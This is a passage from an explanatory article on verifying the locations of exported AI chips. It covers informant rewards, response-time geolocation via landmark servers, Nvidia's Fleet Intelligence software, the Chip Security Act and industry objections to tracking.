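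Rewards for informants could be large. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million to settle a case over alleged illegal exports. An informant in a case of that size could receive $25 million to $76 million. But a dissolved shell company is unlikely to pay a fine, so the scheme would do more to encourage tips about established suppliers than about small smuggling rings.

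Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to help check many kinds of claims under an AI agreement, including claims about chip production. Informants would matter most for chips made in a country's own factories, because those chips leave no record abroad. They would also face much greater risks than a warehouse worker in New Jersey, because they would be exposing their own government. Money would probably do little to persuade them to come forward unless they also had a safe way out of the country.

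### Distance from response time

Many recent AI chips already have a secret key for proving their identity, and they can use it to provide evidence of their location too. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

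Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum. If a landmark server receives the signed reply 10 milliseconds after sending its request, the signal could have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to 1,000 kilometres, but the larger figure is safer because it needs no assumption about the cable. Mainland China is about 2,000 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur at its nearest point, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur could rule out the whole mainland.

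A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less, because indirect routes, network congestion and the time the chip takes to sign all add to the delay. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be 6,000 kilometres away or in the next building. Each fast reply puts the chip inside a circle around one server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Near a border, the servers have to be very close to the chips. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule China out.

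Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The best source for accuracy figures is a small study of a related method, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026). They timed the network connection to rented GPU servers, without using a secret key in the chip, then tested whether the times fitted the claimed location. The test ruled out 11 false locations.

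| Test | Landmarks that gave a time | Radius of the smallest circle | Result compared with claimed site | False sites ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test, server in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Consistent | 9 of 11 |
| V100 server | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km | 11 of 11 |
| B200 server | 169 | 79 km | Within 44 km | 11 of 11 |

In the first test, Reykjavik fitted the measurements as well as Sofia did. The later tests gave better results because they used a large public network of measurement devices, some of which were much closer to the servers. Landmarks can also introduce errors. One device in the B200 test reported an impossibly short time because its registered location was wrong, so Alpay and Alpay discarded it.

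Accuracy of 44 or even 270 kilometres is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, though not to identify a building. But the paper was unreviewed and covered a handful of servers, and nobody was trying to mislead the test. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, and they think chips would probably need better protection against tampering. The landmark servers need protection too, because the result depends on their clocks and positions.

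### What silence would prove

A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't reply. Response times therefore can't be used to locate chips while they are being shipped or stored, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge. This method would also miss chips in a covert data centre with no link to the outside.

If owners had to keep their chips reporting, a chip's silence would at least be a reason to ask about it. Suppose that in a country with a million registered chips, 20,000 are silent on a given day because of repairs, storage or network faults, and another 5,000 because the government has moved them to a secret site. Only one in five of the silent chips has been diverted, so a single day's silence is weak evidence of diversion.

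Persistent silence is much stronger evidence of diversion than brief silence. If nine-tenths of the undiverted chips that are still silent start replying again each month, only 200 of the original 20,000 will be silent after two months, alongside all 5,000 diverted chips. Inspectors could then ask the owner to produce each missing chip, or its remains if it had failed. They could not tell from the silence where a chip was or how it was being used, but the last registered owner would have to explain its absence. This method would miss chips that were never registered, because nobody would expect a reply from them.

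### Nvidia's software and its leverage

Nvidia's location tool, Fleet Intelligence, is part of a system for managing data centres. Customers install an open-source program on their servers, and it sends information about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool has been generally available since May 2026 and works with Hopper chips and the two later generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It verifies a chip's identity cryptographically only for the two later generations, so the evidence is weaker for Hopper chips, including the H100s and H200s in many smuggling cases.

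Jacobs observed in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software was a poor defence against smuggling because it was optional at first. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use it if they want to become official partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software.

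On 30 November Nvidia went further and announced that it would require the tool at all neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the tool covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, and Nvidia will keep making its own checks at customers' sites. Nvidia says tens of millions of its GPUs operate in approved countries, so the tool covers less than 1 per cent of them. Nvidia has given no timetable for the requirement, and according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it hasn't disclosed any penalties.

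Nvidia can still pressure customers by withholding the preferred access to scarce chips that official partners get, and it already refuses repairs and software updates for smuggled hardware. Losing these benefits would hurt a growing cloud company but matter little to a shell company that plans to close after one large order. It would also matter little to a government with a hidden stock, which wouldn't be counting on Nvidia's help.

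Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to introduce a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip can connect, according to an MIT Technology Review interview relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If new chips couldn't run without a current licence, a state would gain much less by hiding them. A lock on new chips wouldn't affect the millions already sold without one, and Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence can't disable a chip.

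### The Chip Security Act and related bills

The Chip Security Act would give location checks a basis in American law. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether advanced chips sent abroad have been diverted. The 2025 version allowed 180 days. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

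The department could choose response-time checks or settle for periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic audits need not be random or at short notice. The objection is fair, because an owner who knew the date could prepare, but the department could fix this in the detailed rules. The duty applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so most chips already installed abroad would fall outside it.

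Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the bill got the last approval it needed from congressional leaders to go into the annual defence bill, along with two others. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so all three measures had a good chance of becoming law, but none had yet done so.

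### Objections to location checks

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Foster, Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm his account. But Nvidia has since announced that it will require foreign neoclouds to use location software, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. None of this shows whether tracking would work against a determined state.

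Industry groups have also complained about the cost. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and that landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates a total below $1 million over several years, based on several dozen servers. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 420 chips at $30,000 each. Inspectors, and staff to follow up on missing replies, would add to the cost and could easily be more expensive than the servers.

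Nvidia's security objection is mainly to remote shutdown. In August 2025 it said that "kill switches and backdoors" would give hackers a way into its chips, as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports. Supporters reply that a response-time check needs neither, and reveals only a chip's identity and approximate location. This reply works well for the basic method, but less well for Fleet Intelligence, which also collects data on how heavily customers use their chips. New software that handles secret keys could also have flaws, so outside experts would need to examine it.

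Foreign customers may still distrust chips that report to an American company, and some might turn to Huawei. Transformer notes that Huawei is far behind in quality and scale, so customers have limited alternatives for now. Existing controls also drive away business. After the November rule, Nvidia stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Buyers in those countries might prefer tracked chips to no chips at all.

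China would be much harder to persuade. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, recounts that China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over claims that the company's chips had location tracking and remote shutdown. China would probably not accept an agreement in which Nvidia ran the landmark servers, but the two governments could run them jointly. China might also be more willing to share its chips' approximate locations than to give access to its data centres. Huawei's chips would also need secret keys that foreign inspectors could trust, so the inspectors would have to see how Huawei creates and protects the keys.
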